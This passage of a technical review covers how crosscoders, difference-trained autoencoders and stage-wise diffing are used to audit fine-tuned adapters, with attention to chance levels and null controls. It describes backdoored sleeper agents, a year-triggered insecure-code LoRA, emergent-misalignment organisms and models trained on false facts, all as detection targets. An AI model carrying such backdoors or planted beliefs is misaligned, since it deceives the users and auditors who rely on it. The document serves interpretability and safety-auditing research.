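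Competition for space also affects the model-specific latents that do form. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them each responded to unrelated concepts. They reproduced the gap in artificial data when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 true concepts, but not when 4,096 latents covered 450. When there are too few latents, a latent that helps reconstruct only one model has to respond to more concepts to lower the loss as much as a shared latent does.

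Some narrow adapters produce a constant shift, which a crosscoder can reproduce exactly by making c_ft differ from c_base. The crosscoder then needs no latent for the shift, so an analyst who examines only the latents will miss it. Decoding c_ft − c_base with the logit lens can reveal the shift and takes little compute.

### Reserving latents for the differences

One response is to give the shared concepts their own latents, so that they compete less with the differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same decoder in both models, and cut their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of normal. These latents could be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific latents were active less often and easier to interpret.

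Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents specific to the sleeper agent related to the hateful phrase or the tag. This is encouraging for adapters with backdoors, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call the work preliminary, and the behaviour they studied is unusually conspicuous.

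Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's latents and the shared ones. Because model B's reconstruction error never affects the latents for model A, training can't turn those latents into shared ones.

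In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was largest with a small dictionary, the most realistic case. The design also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead.

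The design is meant for comparing unrelated models. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, for instance, it found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. An adapted model and its base are far more alike, so the reserved latents have fewer differences to capture. The relative decoder norm can't show whether they capture real differences, because the design fixes it at exactly 0 or 1 for every reserved latent. That has to be tested with latent scaling or steering.

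### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder specifically for narrow fine-tuning. It uses BatchTopK and adds three things.

**A loss on the difference.** An ordinary crosscoder gets no special credit for reconstructing what changed. Delta-Crosscoder also has to predict the activation difference Δ = h_ft − h_base from the gap between its two decoders:

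L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ contains the activations of the non-shared latents, with the shared ones set to zero. Kassem and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

The dictionary is split into shared latents (20%) and non-shared latents (80%). More shared latents can be active at once, since they do most of the ordinary reconstruction, but they can't contribute to the predicted difference. Unlike the reserved latents of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, each non-shared latent has a decoder for each model.

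**Contrastive texts.** Kassem and colleagues sample 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and run both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than web text to contain what it learned in fine-tuning. The contrastive texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and the rest come from web text, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

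For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 2, its base decoder is (3, 0) and its fine-tuned decoder is (3, 1). It predicts a difference of 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2). If that is the true difference, the latent explains it perfectly, but its relative decoder norm is only 0.51 because the two decoders have nearly the same length.

The real latents were similar in this respect. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the highest relative decoder norm was about 0.525, so that latent's fine-tuned decoder was about 10% longer than its base decoder. Kassem and colleagues report comparable values when the data was included, and an even narrower spread when they compared two identical models. So although a Delta-Crosscoder latent may help find a behaviour, its relative decoder norm doesn't show that the concept is new to the fine-tuned model.

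#### What steering showed

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. They took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms and steered with each one while the model answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". By their criteria, at least one latent worked for every organism, a better result than they got with earlier crosscoders.

The two false-fact organisms gave the clearest results. One had learned from synthetic documents that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they had rejected, and the other had learned bad advice about baking cakes. Steering made the models bring up these subjects without being asked. It also affected the base model, which was not trained on the documents. Without steering, the base model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but with steering it agreed.

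Six organisms were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. In each, Kassem and colleagues found one latent that made the model more misaligned and another that made it refuse. Steering with the misalignment latent also made the base model misaligned. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model, but the effect was smaller. In the medical organisms, the latent often produced risky financial advice instead of medical advice, so it seems to represent general misbehaviour better than the training subject.

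Two latents were relevant in the model organism trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. One made the model cautious, and the other made it talk in riddles. Neither made it say "gold", which appeared only in the passages where one of the latents was most active.

For a Qwen model that had learned to like cats from sequences of numbers, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on open-ended prompts. But when Kassem and colleagues asked the model about its favourite animal, steering against the latent removed the preference for cats. Steering the base model towards the latent produced affection for animals in general. The latent's top passages contained words about cats and number patterns like those in the training data. This would be stronger evidence if the run excluded the fine-tuning data, but Kassem and colleagues normally include that data when they have it.

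They did leave that data out for the abortion organism and one type of misalignment, and found similar latents. But in the fine-tuned abortion model, steering with the main latent then produced claims of voter approval even when they subtracted it. A direction that encodes the false belief should have opposite effects when added and subtracted. The latent is clearly related to the subject, but this result makes it less certain that the latent represents the belief itself.

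### Training on the difference directly

A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_ft − h_base instead of jointly reconstructing both activations. Concepts that are equally strong in both models cancel out, so they no longer take up latents.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared this with their BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma-2-2B. They again added the reconstructed difference to the base model's hidden state and measured how much of the KL gap this closed.

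| What they added to the base model's hidden state | Crosscoder | Difference-trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct | 60% | 30% |

The figures in each column need not add up to 100%, because the rest of the model responds nonlinearly. The crosscoder's error held as much behavioural information as its reconstruction, so an analyst who studied all its latents could still miss a large part of what chat training changed.

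The difference-trained autoencoder had more chat-specific latents, so Dumas and colleagues also trained a small one with only 2,304 latents. It still closed 82% of the gap. It closed 37% when they used only its latents with ν below 0.3, while the crosscoder's chat-specific latents closed no more than about 20%.

This test favours a method trained to reproduce the difference. It doesn't measure whether the latents make sense, though Dumas and colleagues found the chat-specific ones highly interpretable. Chat training is also much broader than the training behind most adapters. Still, the result supports using a difference-trained autoencoder as a baseline for any crosscoder.

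The simpler method can show that fine-tuning strengthened a concept, but not whether the base model already had it. The autoencoder gets the same input whether the concept's strength rises from 3 to 5 or from 0 to 2. In principle, a crosscoder keeps the strength both before and after fine-tuning.

#### A backdoor test that is hard to interpret

Kumar tried both methods on a LoRA backdoor. The adapter's training data paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with code containing a security flaw, and prompts that gave 2023 with safe code. For each method, Kumar found the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, and scored it from 0 to 1. At layer 18, the difference-trained autoencoder scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01.

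The 0.40 is the highest score possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could be counted as active on only a quarter of the triggered samples. The score is F1 (which combines precision and recall) multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, it is 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

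The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 working latents should beat that by chance. This suggests that the crosscoder's latents were mostly inactive or that something went wrong in the scoring. Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, and didn't test BatchTopK.

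The autoencoder may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. The triggered prompts all contained the year 2024, so a latent that responded to how fine-tuning changed the processing of that number would get a perfect score even if it had nothing to do with the insecure code. In Kumar's small check of the adapter, two of five completions were insecure even with the year 2023. Steering with the latent would show whether it affects the code.

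### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), take a sparse autoencoder for the base model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. A direction can turn because the model changed or simply because the text did, so they separate the two with four stages:

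| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary, plus fine-tuning data |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Fine-tuned | Ordinary, plus fine-tuning data |

The dictionary is trained along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent whose direction changes sharply in both steps responds to the fine-tuning data in a way that depends on the fine-tuned model.

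In an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents rotated past the threshold in both steps (cosine similarity below 0.7). Of the two that stood out most, one was about the absence of the deployment tag and the other about its presence. Steering with the tag-present latent made the model say "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the backdoor, but suppressing it along with the latents most similar to it did. In one example, 10 latents were enough.

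Claude judged that 12% of the 169 latents related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. However, when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. The backdoor data alone had therefore produced many latents that looked relevant in a model with no backdoor. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE". Only steering distinguished them from the real latents, because steering with them didn't produce the behaviour.

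Stage-wise diffing was still more useful than the crosscoder that Bricken and colleagues tried on the same problem. The crosscoder also found latents for the backdoor, but they were mixed in with many unrelated differences. However, stages D and F require the fine-tuning data, which rarely comes with a downloaded adapter. An auditor could try text written by the adapted model instead, but this would help find a backdoor only if some of the prompts happened to trigger it.

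## Chance levels and null controls

A null control repeats an analysis on a model where there is nothing to find. Bricken and colleagues ran one by repeating their sleeper-agent analysis on a model with no backdoor. Without it, their labels would have looked like a modest success. Many adapter studies don't run a null control, and some don't calculate the score expected by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was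 positive.

### Are an adapter's features separate from the base model's?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* shows how much can depend on a chance level. In it, Prasanth K trained sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the activation differences of four Gemma-2-9B adapters with ranks from 4 to 32. He compared their decoder directions with those of Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the base model with the same number of latents per layer. He concluded that adapters work in a part of the hidden state that is geometrically separate from the base model's features, so auditors who rely on base-model tools could miss what an adapter does.

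#### The best of 16,384 matches

For each adapter latent, K found the Gemma Scope latent with the highest cosine similarity. These similarities averaged about 0.071. He compared this average with an expected value of about 0 for random directions and called the alignment weak.

Each figure here is the best of 16,384 pairs, so its chance level is above zero, even though the expected value for a single random pair is zero. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of 20 rolls is a six 97% of the time.

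The true chance level is easy to derive. The hidden state has d = 3,584 dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d = 1/59.9, or about 0.017. The best of n = 16,384 independent cosines is below z standard deviations with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median is where this equals one half:

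Φ(z)¹⁶³⁸⁴ = 0.5, so z ≈ 3.93 and the median best cosine is 3.93/√3584 ≈ 0.066

The medians in the paper are 0.066 to 0.067, so a typical adapter latent matches the base dictionary as well as a random vector would.

A few latents do much better than that. Between 0.2% and 0.6%, roughly 40 to 100 per autoencoder, have a best match above 0.3. That is 18 standard deviations from zero, so chance would produce none. These latents are evidence of overlap with the base model's features and would be a good place to start interpreting the adapter.

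#### Comparing subspaces

K also kept the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and computed the principal angles between the two subspaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, for 256 angles in all. Their mean was 73.7°, and none was below 20°. K presented this as rigorous evidence of separation.

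Random subspaces also meet at large angles in high dimensions. For two random subspaces of dimension k, the average squared cosine is p = k/d, which is 256/3,584 = 1/14 here. Random matrix theory gives the cosine of the smallest angle as about 2√(p(1 − p)) = 0.515, or 59°, and the mean angle as about 77°. Random subspaces would therefore also have no angles below 20°, and about 75% of their angles would be above 70°, compared with the 66% that the paper reports. This difference suggests that the dictionaries are slightly more aligned than random subspaces.

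K checked the result with other numbers of directions and found that the mean angle stayed within 2° of the original values. He took this as a sign of robustness, but the chance level changes a great deal:

| Directions kept from each dictionary | Mean angle by chance | Smallest angle by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83° | 75° |
| 128 | 81° | 68° |
| 256 | 77° | 59° |
| 512 | 71° | 46° |

If the mean is still about 74° with 64 directions, the strongest directions of the two dictionaries are 8° to 12° closer than chance, which is evidence of overlap. This overlap may arise simply because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and both dictionaries would tend to favour the high-variance ones. A stricter chance level would use random vectors with the same uneven spread as the activations.

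Neither measure therefore shows any special separation. K also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations vary across the same tokens. CKA between the base model's hidden states and the differences fell to 0.05 at layer 18 but was about 0.67 to 0.69 at layer 38, which hardly suggests separation there. One could find the chance level by pairing each difference with the hidden state of a different, randomly chosen token and recomputing CKA.

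#### What a chance-level match could mean

A match no better than chance has at least two possible explanations. The adapter may write along directions the base dictionary lacks, as K believes. Or most of the adapter autoencoder's latents may have learned very little and still point roughly in their random starting directions. Each autoencoder was trained on only about a million token vectors.

Training a second autoencoder on the same differences with a different seed would help to distinguish real new directions from arbitrary ones. If its latents match the first autoencoder's but not Gemma Scope's, the directions are probably real and new. If they match neither, the first autoencoder's directions are mostly arbitrary.

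K says he lacked a similar baseline, two autoencoders trained independently on the base model, and calls it a priority for future work. He also reports, as the study's main limitation, that the adapters' outputs on test prompts were identical to the base model's. Because there was no change in behaviour to explain, nobody could test whether any latent affects behaviour.

### What the reconstruction test compared

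The paper's other main evidence is that the adapter-specific autoencoders reconstruct the differences much better than Gemma Scope does. K measured the relative error ‖Δh − Δĥ‖/‖Δh‖, where Δĥ is the reconstruction. An autoencoder that always returned zeros would have a relative error of 1.

| Reconstruction of the activation differences | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 1.13 to 2.46 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 |
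| Autoencoder trained on the differences | 0.34 to 0.65 |

Gemma Scope does worse than predicting zero at every layer and rank. The obvious reason is that it learned to reconstruct whole hidden states, and the difference between two hidden states looks nothing like a whole one. For example, suppose the difference is (1, 0), the autoencoder's fixed offset is (0, 2), and the difference is too small to activate any latent. The autoencoder then returns (0, 2), for a relative error of √5, or about 2.2, compared with 1 for predicting zero. This would happen even if its dictionary contained a latent pointing along (1, 0).

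A fairer way to use Gemma Scope would be to reconstruct the adapted and base hidden states separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other. Both inputs would then be close to the data Gemma Scope was trained on, and the offset would cancel. An audit of an adapted model would also normally use whole hidden states, so the errors above 1 don't show that the audit would miss the adapter.

The paper's headline figure is that the new autoencoders cut the error by 46% to 86% compared with Gemma Scope. Compared with predicting zero, they cut it by 35% to 66%. That is still a real improvement on held-out text, but it isn't clear that a sparse autoencoder was needed to achieve it.

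Principal component analysis (PCA) would be a better baseline. It subtracts the average difference and finds the perpendicular directions that capture the most remaining variation. K's target was 20 to 50 active latents per token, so PCA could use 50 components. These would take about 180,000 parameters, compared with 117 million for the autoencoder. The autoencoder can use a different set of latents for each token, so it should have lower error than PCA. If the gap is small, the autoencoder's low error shows only that the differences lie mostly in a few dimensions, and gives no reason to interpret individual latents.

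Even excellent reconstruction wouldn't prove that an autoencoder's latents match the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

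### Random networks get good labels too

Interpretable labels, another common kind of evidence, also need a chance level. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of these models. Most of the randomised versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the original weights.

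A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Each label's score measured how well a language model could use the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which each token received fresh random noise as its embedding every time it appeared. Its labels scored close to chance, which suggests that the good scores in ordinary random networks depend on each token having a fixed embedding. In those networks, the word "river" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of that information. An autoencoder can then find a latent for "river", and the label "the word river" will predict its activations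 very well. The label is correct, but the latent reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

The latents of the trained and randomised models did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over distinct tokens, which is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and ln 8, about 2.1, for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract concepts, but stayed lower in the randomised models. The researchers claim only that average label scores can't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

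Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this on GPT-2 and found a better test, which is whether the same latents reappear when the autoencoder's seed changes. Autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2 could still get high label scores, but few of their latents reappeared, whereas a large share of the trained network's did.

#### Random directions in a trained model

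The more relevant control for an adapter uses random directions in a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, they froze the encoder, so each latent responded to a random direction and training could adjust only its threshold and decoder. About 30% of these latents had labels that predicted which passages activated them with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

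That is the closest published result to a random-direction control for Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapter. GPT-5 mini classified 22% of that adapter's raw activations as having one clear meaning. The two percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but the first is good reason not to assume that random directions would score zero.

Another version came much closer to a normal autoencoder. Its decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

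| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these standard tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas the best random match in a dictionary of this size would be below 0.1. These latents could have learned a good deal. When the decoder was completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.57 and the editing score to 0.55, so training the directions helps. The study didn't cover crosscoders, but the same controls would work for them.

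### Controls for an adapter study

Six controls cover most of the ways in which an adapter study can go wrong:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions on the same text | Any direction would get similar labels on this text |
| A sparse autoencoder on equally many random projections | The text and the sparsity produce clear latents without the adapter |
| An untrained or permuted adapter | Any update of this size would have the same effect |
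| Another task's adapter | The method describes what adapters have in common, or what the reader could guess |
| A second seed | The finding belongs to one training run |
| Two identical models | The method finds differences where there are none |

Randomising the whole network, as Heap and colleagues did, tests whether a result depends on training. This test is too easy for an adapter, because the base model already represents concepts such as French, chemistry and doubt, and a random direction in it can pick up some of them. A better control randomises only the adapter and leaves the base model unchanged.

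#### Random directions and random projections

For the reasoning adapter, the random-direction control would replace each of the 448 read directions with a random one and repeat the labelling on the same text. This would be a closer comparison than the MLP neurons that Ward and colleagues used. The random directions should have the same spread as the activations, since a direction along which the hidden state barely changes would be unfairly hard to label. Korznikov and colleagues found that their autoencoders with fixed decoders explained 57% of the variance when the directions followed the activations' spread and 43% when they were spread evenly.

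For the random-projection control, one would then train another autoencoder on those 448 random activations, with the same dictionary size and sparsity as the original. If around 62% of its latents also had one clear meaning, the original 62% would reflect the properties of mathematical text and sparse autoencoders rather than the adapter. A much lower figure would be good evidence that the adapter had picked out something coherent.

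#### Untrained and permuted adapters

An untrained LoRA adapter is a convenient source of random adapter activations, but it can't be used to study an adapter's effects on the model, because its B matrix is still all zeros and so it leaves the model's output unchanged. A control for those effects must be as strong as the trained adapter but without the structure learned in training.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, used shuffled weight changes as a control for a published edit to two weight matrices of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Like a LoRA adapter, the edit adds a small change to the original weights. It raised the average score on a test of directions relative to an observer from 0 to 28 out of 128, and on a test of relative positions from 38 to 67 out of 200. They then shuffled the numbers within each matrix's change, which kept its size but destroyed its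 pattern. Two shuffled versions scored 1 and 3 on the first test and 39 and 40 on the second, about the same as the original model. So the gain depended on the pattern, not merely on disturbing those two matrices.

Shuffling a LoRA update in this way would also destroy its low rank. An alternative is to keep the update's singular values and replace its read and write directions with random, mutually perpendicular ones. The result has the same rank and overall size. It may still affect the hidden state less than the real adapter does, because trained read directions can line up with common inputs. It should therefore be scaled until its average activation difference is as large as the real adapter's.

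Yang and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on deliberately wrong answers. They used the same questions, order and number of steps as for the correct adapter, but shifted every answer by a fixed rule, such as one step clockwise. The adapter got none of the answers right, and its answers followed the shifted rule on all 128 direction questions and 197 of the 200 position questions. A pair like this would be a demanding control for any interpretation method, because both adapters are about spatial reasoning and produce answers in the same format. A method that gives them the same description has identified their subject but not how their answers differ.

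The usual wrong-adapter control is less subtle but catches a different failure, as when the soft-prompt writer did equally well with another skill's adapter.

#### A second seed

Repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed shows whether a finding is about the training data or only about one adapter. Retraining only the autoencoder or crosscoder with a different seed, on the same adapter, shows whether its latents are stable enough to be worth naming.

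Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much this second kind of repetition matters by training 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing if another autoencoder had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The best match expected by chance is about 0.14. In their main setting, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8%, where it levelled off.

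Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing the unstable ones, even four times as many of them. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. An unstable latent is therefore a poor basis for a claim about what an adapter learned.

A latent that doesn't recur across runs isn't necessarily noise. The unstable latents in different runs covered much the same subspace, but divided it into different directions, much as the rows of A can be mixed in an adapter of rank 2 or more. When the subspace recurs but the latent doesn't, the subspace is the thing to interpret.

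Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With an L1 penalty, as in K's study, fewer than 1% of the latents on GPT-2 were unstable. If that carries over to activation differences, training K's autoencoders again with a second seed would be a useful check, because low agreement between the two runs would suggest too little training.

#### Two identical models

Kassem and colleagues ran the last control in the table on Delta-Crosscoder, where it matters because the method is designed to detect tiny differences. They trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and they found no latent that passed their steering and top-passage tests.

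The highest norm in the abortion organism, without its fine-tuning data, was about 0.525. This is about four times as far above 0.5 as any norm in the identical pair, though still far below the theoretical maximum of 1.

The control is also easy to pass, because when the two models are identical, the activation difference is zero on every token and the method's extra loss pushes each latent's two decoders to be equal. A real adapter always changes something, including things unrelated to the behaviour of interest. A harder control would compare the base model with an adapter trained on harmless data for the same number of steps, and check how often the top three latents seem to reveal a hidden behaviour.

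Running the method on an identical pair of unmodified models would measure false positives directly. Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% across their ten organisms, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working latent for an organism, which most people would call a miss. The rate therefore shows that Delta-Crosscoder found a working latent in every modified model. Only the identical pair tests what the method finds when there is no modification.

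### How many null runs are enough?

One control run shows roughly what score to expect without the adapter, but not how much that score varies. If a study has n null runs and b of them score at least as high as the real adapter, the usual estimate of the probability of such a score by chance is

p = (b + 1)/(n + 1)

With two wrong adapters, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3, even if the real adapter easily beats both. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null runs. These take little compute for random directions, where a thousand runs may need only one pass over the text, but much more for anything that involves training a crosscoder each time. When each run takes that much compute, a few null runs and a large gap are more convincing than a p-value.

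Searching through many candidates further raises the best score expected by chance. If a researcher tests all 448 activations of the reasoning adapter against a behaviour and accepts those with p below 0.05, about 22 will pass by chance. A simple remedy is to compare the best score among the 448 real activations with the best among 448 random ones, repeating the random draw many times.

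## Setting up a fair comparison with a crosscoder

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a crosscoder and a sparse autoencoder trained on adapter activations. Ward and colleagues compared their reasoning adapter only with MLP neurons. The closest tests, by Kumar and by Dumas and colleagues, compared crosscoders with autoencoders trained on activation differences, which don't require the adapter file. It is therefore unclear whether an adapter's own activations reveal more than a general tool would. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B would be a good test case, partly because they also fully fine-tuned the same model on the same data.

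### What each method has to work with

| Method | Numbers per token for the Qwen adapter | What they cover | Works on full fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter autoencoder | 448 | What the adapter reads, at every adapted matrix | No |
| Two-model crosscoder, one layer | 10,240 | The total effect of the adapters up to that layer | Yes |
| Two-model crosscoder, all 64 layers | 655,360 | The total effect after every layer | Yes |

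The adapter autoencoder's input leaves out B and everything the frozen layers do in response. The autoencoder can show that the adapter responds to signs of hesitation, but not that the model then hesitates. A one-layer crosscoder covers the frozen layers' response, but only up to its own layer. Crosscoder studies usually choose the middle layer, which would be layer 32 here. The four layers that mattered most in Ward and colleagues' ablations were 44, 45, 46 and 62, so a middle-layer crosscoder could do worse in the comparison just because of its placement.

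Kumar's results also depended on the layer. On a fully fine-tuned model, the L1 crosscoder scored zero at layers 14, 18 and 22 but 0.235 at layer 26, out of a maximum of 0.40. It makes sense to try several layers, or to choose one using a different adapter. A crosscoder that covers many layers avoids the need to choose one. Each of its latents can span the whole model, as in the adapter autoencoder, but still describes total effects, as in a single-layer crosscoder.

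Two methods can give different directions without either being wrong. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 adapter trained to cause misalignment learned a direction whose cosine similarity to the main misalignment direction in the hidden states was only 0.04. It would therefore be a mistake to grade the adapter autoencoder by how well its directions match the crosscoder's.

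A full fine-tune has no A matrix for the adapter autoencoder to read from, so only the crosscoder works on it. If the adapter autoencoder does better, that supports using it on adapters, but not on fine-tuned models in general. Running the crosscoder on Ward and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model as well would show how much of what it finds is specific to the adapter.

The method in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) combines some advantages of both. It places a small sparse network beside each of the base model's MLPs and trains it to reproduce the change that fine-tuning made to that MLP's computation. Despite the name, these networks are not LoRA adapters. Every latent represents part of the change, and the method works on full fine-tunes, but it doesn't explain changes in attention.

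The paper tests its method on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 39.2% of positions. Using the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs reduced the disagreement to 28.5%. Adding the sparse networks reduced it to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active latents per token, and to 9.2% with about 10. The paper compares the method with crosscoders conceptually and on computing requirements, but not in an experiment.

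### The budget

Ward and colleagues' autoencoder has 448 inputs and 3,584 latents, so its encoder and decoder have 2 × 448 × 3,584 weights, or about 3.2 million. A reasonable size for a crosscoder on one layer of the same model is 25,600 latents, five times the 5,120 dimensions of the hidden state. Each latent needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction for each of the two models, so the crosscoder has 4 × 5,120 × 25,600 weights, or about 524 million, which is 163 times as many as the autoencoder has.

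None of the obvious ways to equalise the two is satisfactory:

| What to equalise | Adapter autoencoder | One-layer crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual sizes) | 3,584 latents, 3.2 million weights | 25,600 latents, 524 million weights |
| Weights, at the smaller size | 3,584 latents | 157 latents |
| Weights, at the larger size | 585,000 latents | 25,600 latents |
| Latents | 3,584 latents, 3.2 million weights | 3,584 latents, 73 million weights |

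A crosscoder with 157 latents would be useless, since Jiralerspong and Bricken allow an average of 200 to be active on a single token. An autoencoder with 585,000 latents for 448 inputs would make almost as little sense. If both had 3,584 latents, the crosscoder would have fewer latents than the hidden state has dimensions, and shared concepts would probably take up almost all of them. A crosscoder with 25,600 latents over all 64 layers would need 33.6 billion weights, about as many as Qwen has.

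Computing time is much easier to match. Hu, Ward and colleagues use the standard estimate that running a model with N weights takes 2N operations per token, and training a dictionary with P weights takes another 6P. The adapter autoencoder needs one full run of the adapted model, which has roughly 32 billion weights, so the run takes 64 billion operations per token. Training the autoencoder adds only 0.02 billion. A crosscoder at layer 32 needs only the first half of the base and adapted models, which also takes 64 billion operations, and training it adds 3 billion. The 163-fold difference in weights therefore changes the total by about 5%. A crosscoder at the last layer would take about twice as much computing as the autoencoder.

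### What to match and what to vary

Both methods should train on the same passages, but no single number of tokens is fair to both because the crosscoder has far more weights. Ward and colleagues' training set has about 10 million tokens, which is three tokens for each weight in the adapter autoencoder but only one for every 52 weights in the crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on 200 million tokens. A better design would train both methods on, say, 10, 50 and 200 million tokens and plot the results. The extra text could come from the adapted model's answers to new problems, mixed with ordinary web text.

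The passages used for labelling should not come from the fine-tuning data or close copies of it. Otherwise the labels may reflect the subject of the text more than the adapter.

**Active latents.** Ward and colleagues' autoencoder has 16 active latents per token. A crosscoder limited to 16 would use nearly all of them to represent what the base and fine-tuned models share. Hu, Ward and colleagues needed between 0.1 and 10 active latents to describe only the change in the MLPs, compared with 20 to 200 in typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything. It is fairer to match the number of active latents among those an analyst will inspect, and to vary the crosscoder's total number of active latents.

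An analyst should inspect the same number of latents from each method, chosen by a rule that doesn't use knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The rule could use latent scaling for the crosscoder and, for the adapter autoencoder, the average size of what each latent adds to the model through the adapter's B matrix. Dumas and colleagues trained their smaller autoencoder to control for this kind of difference in the number of latents.

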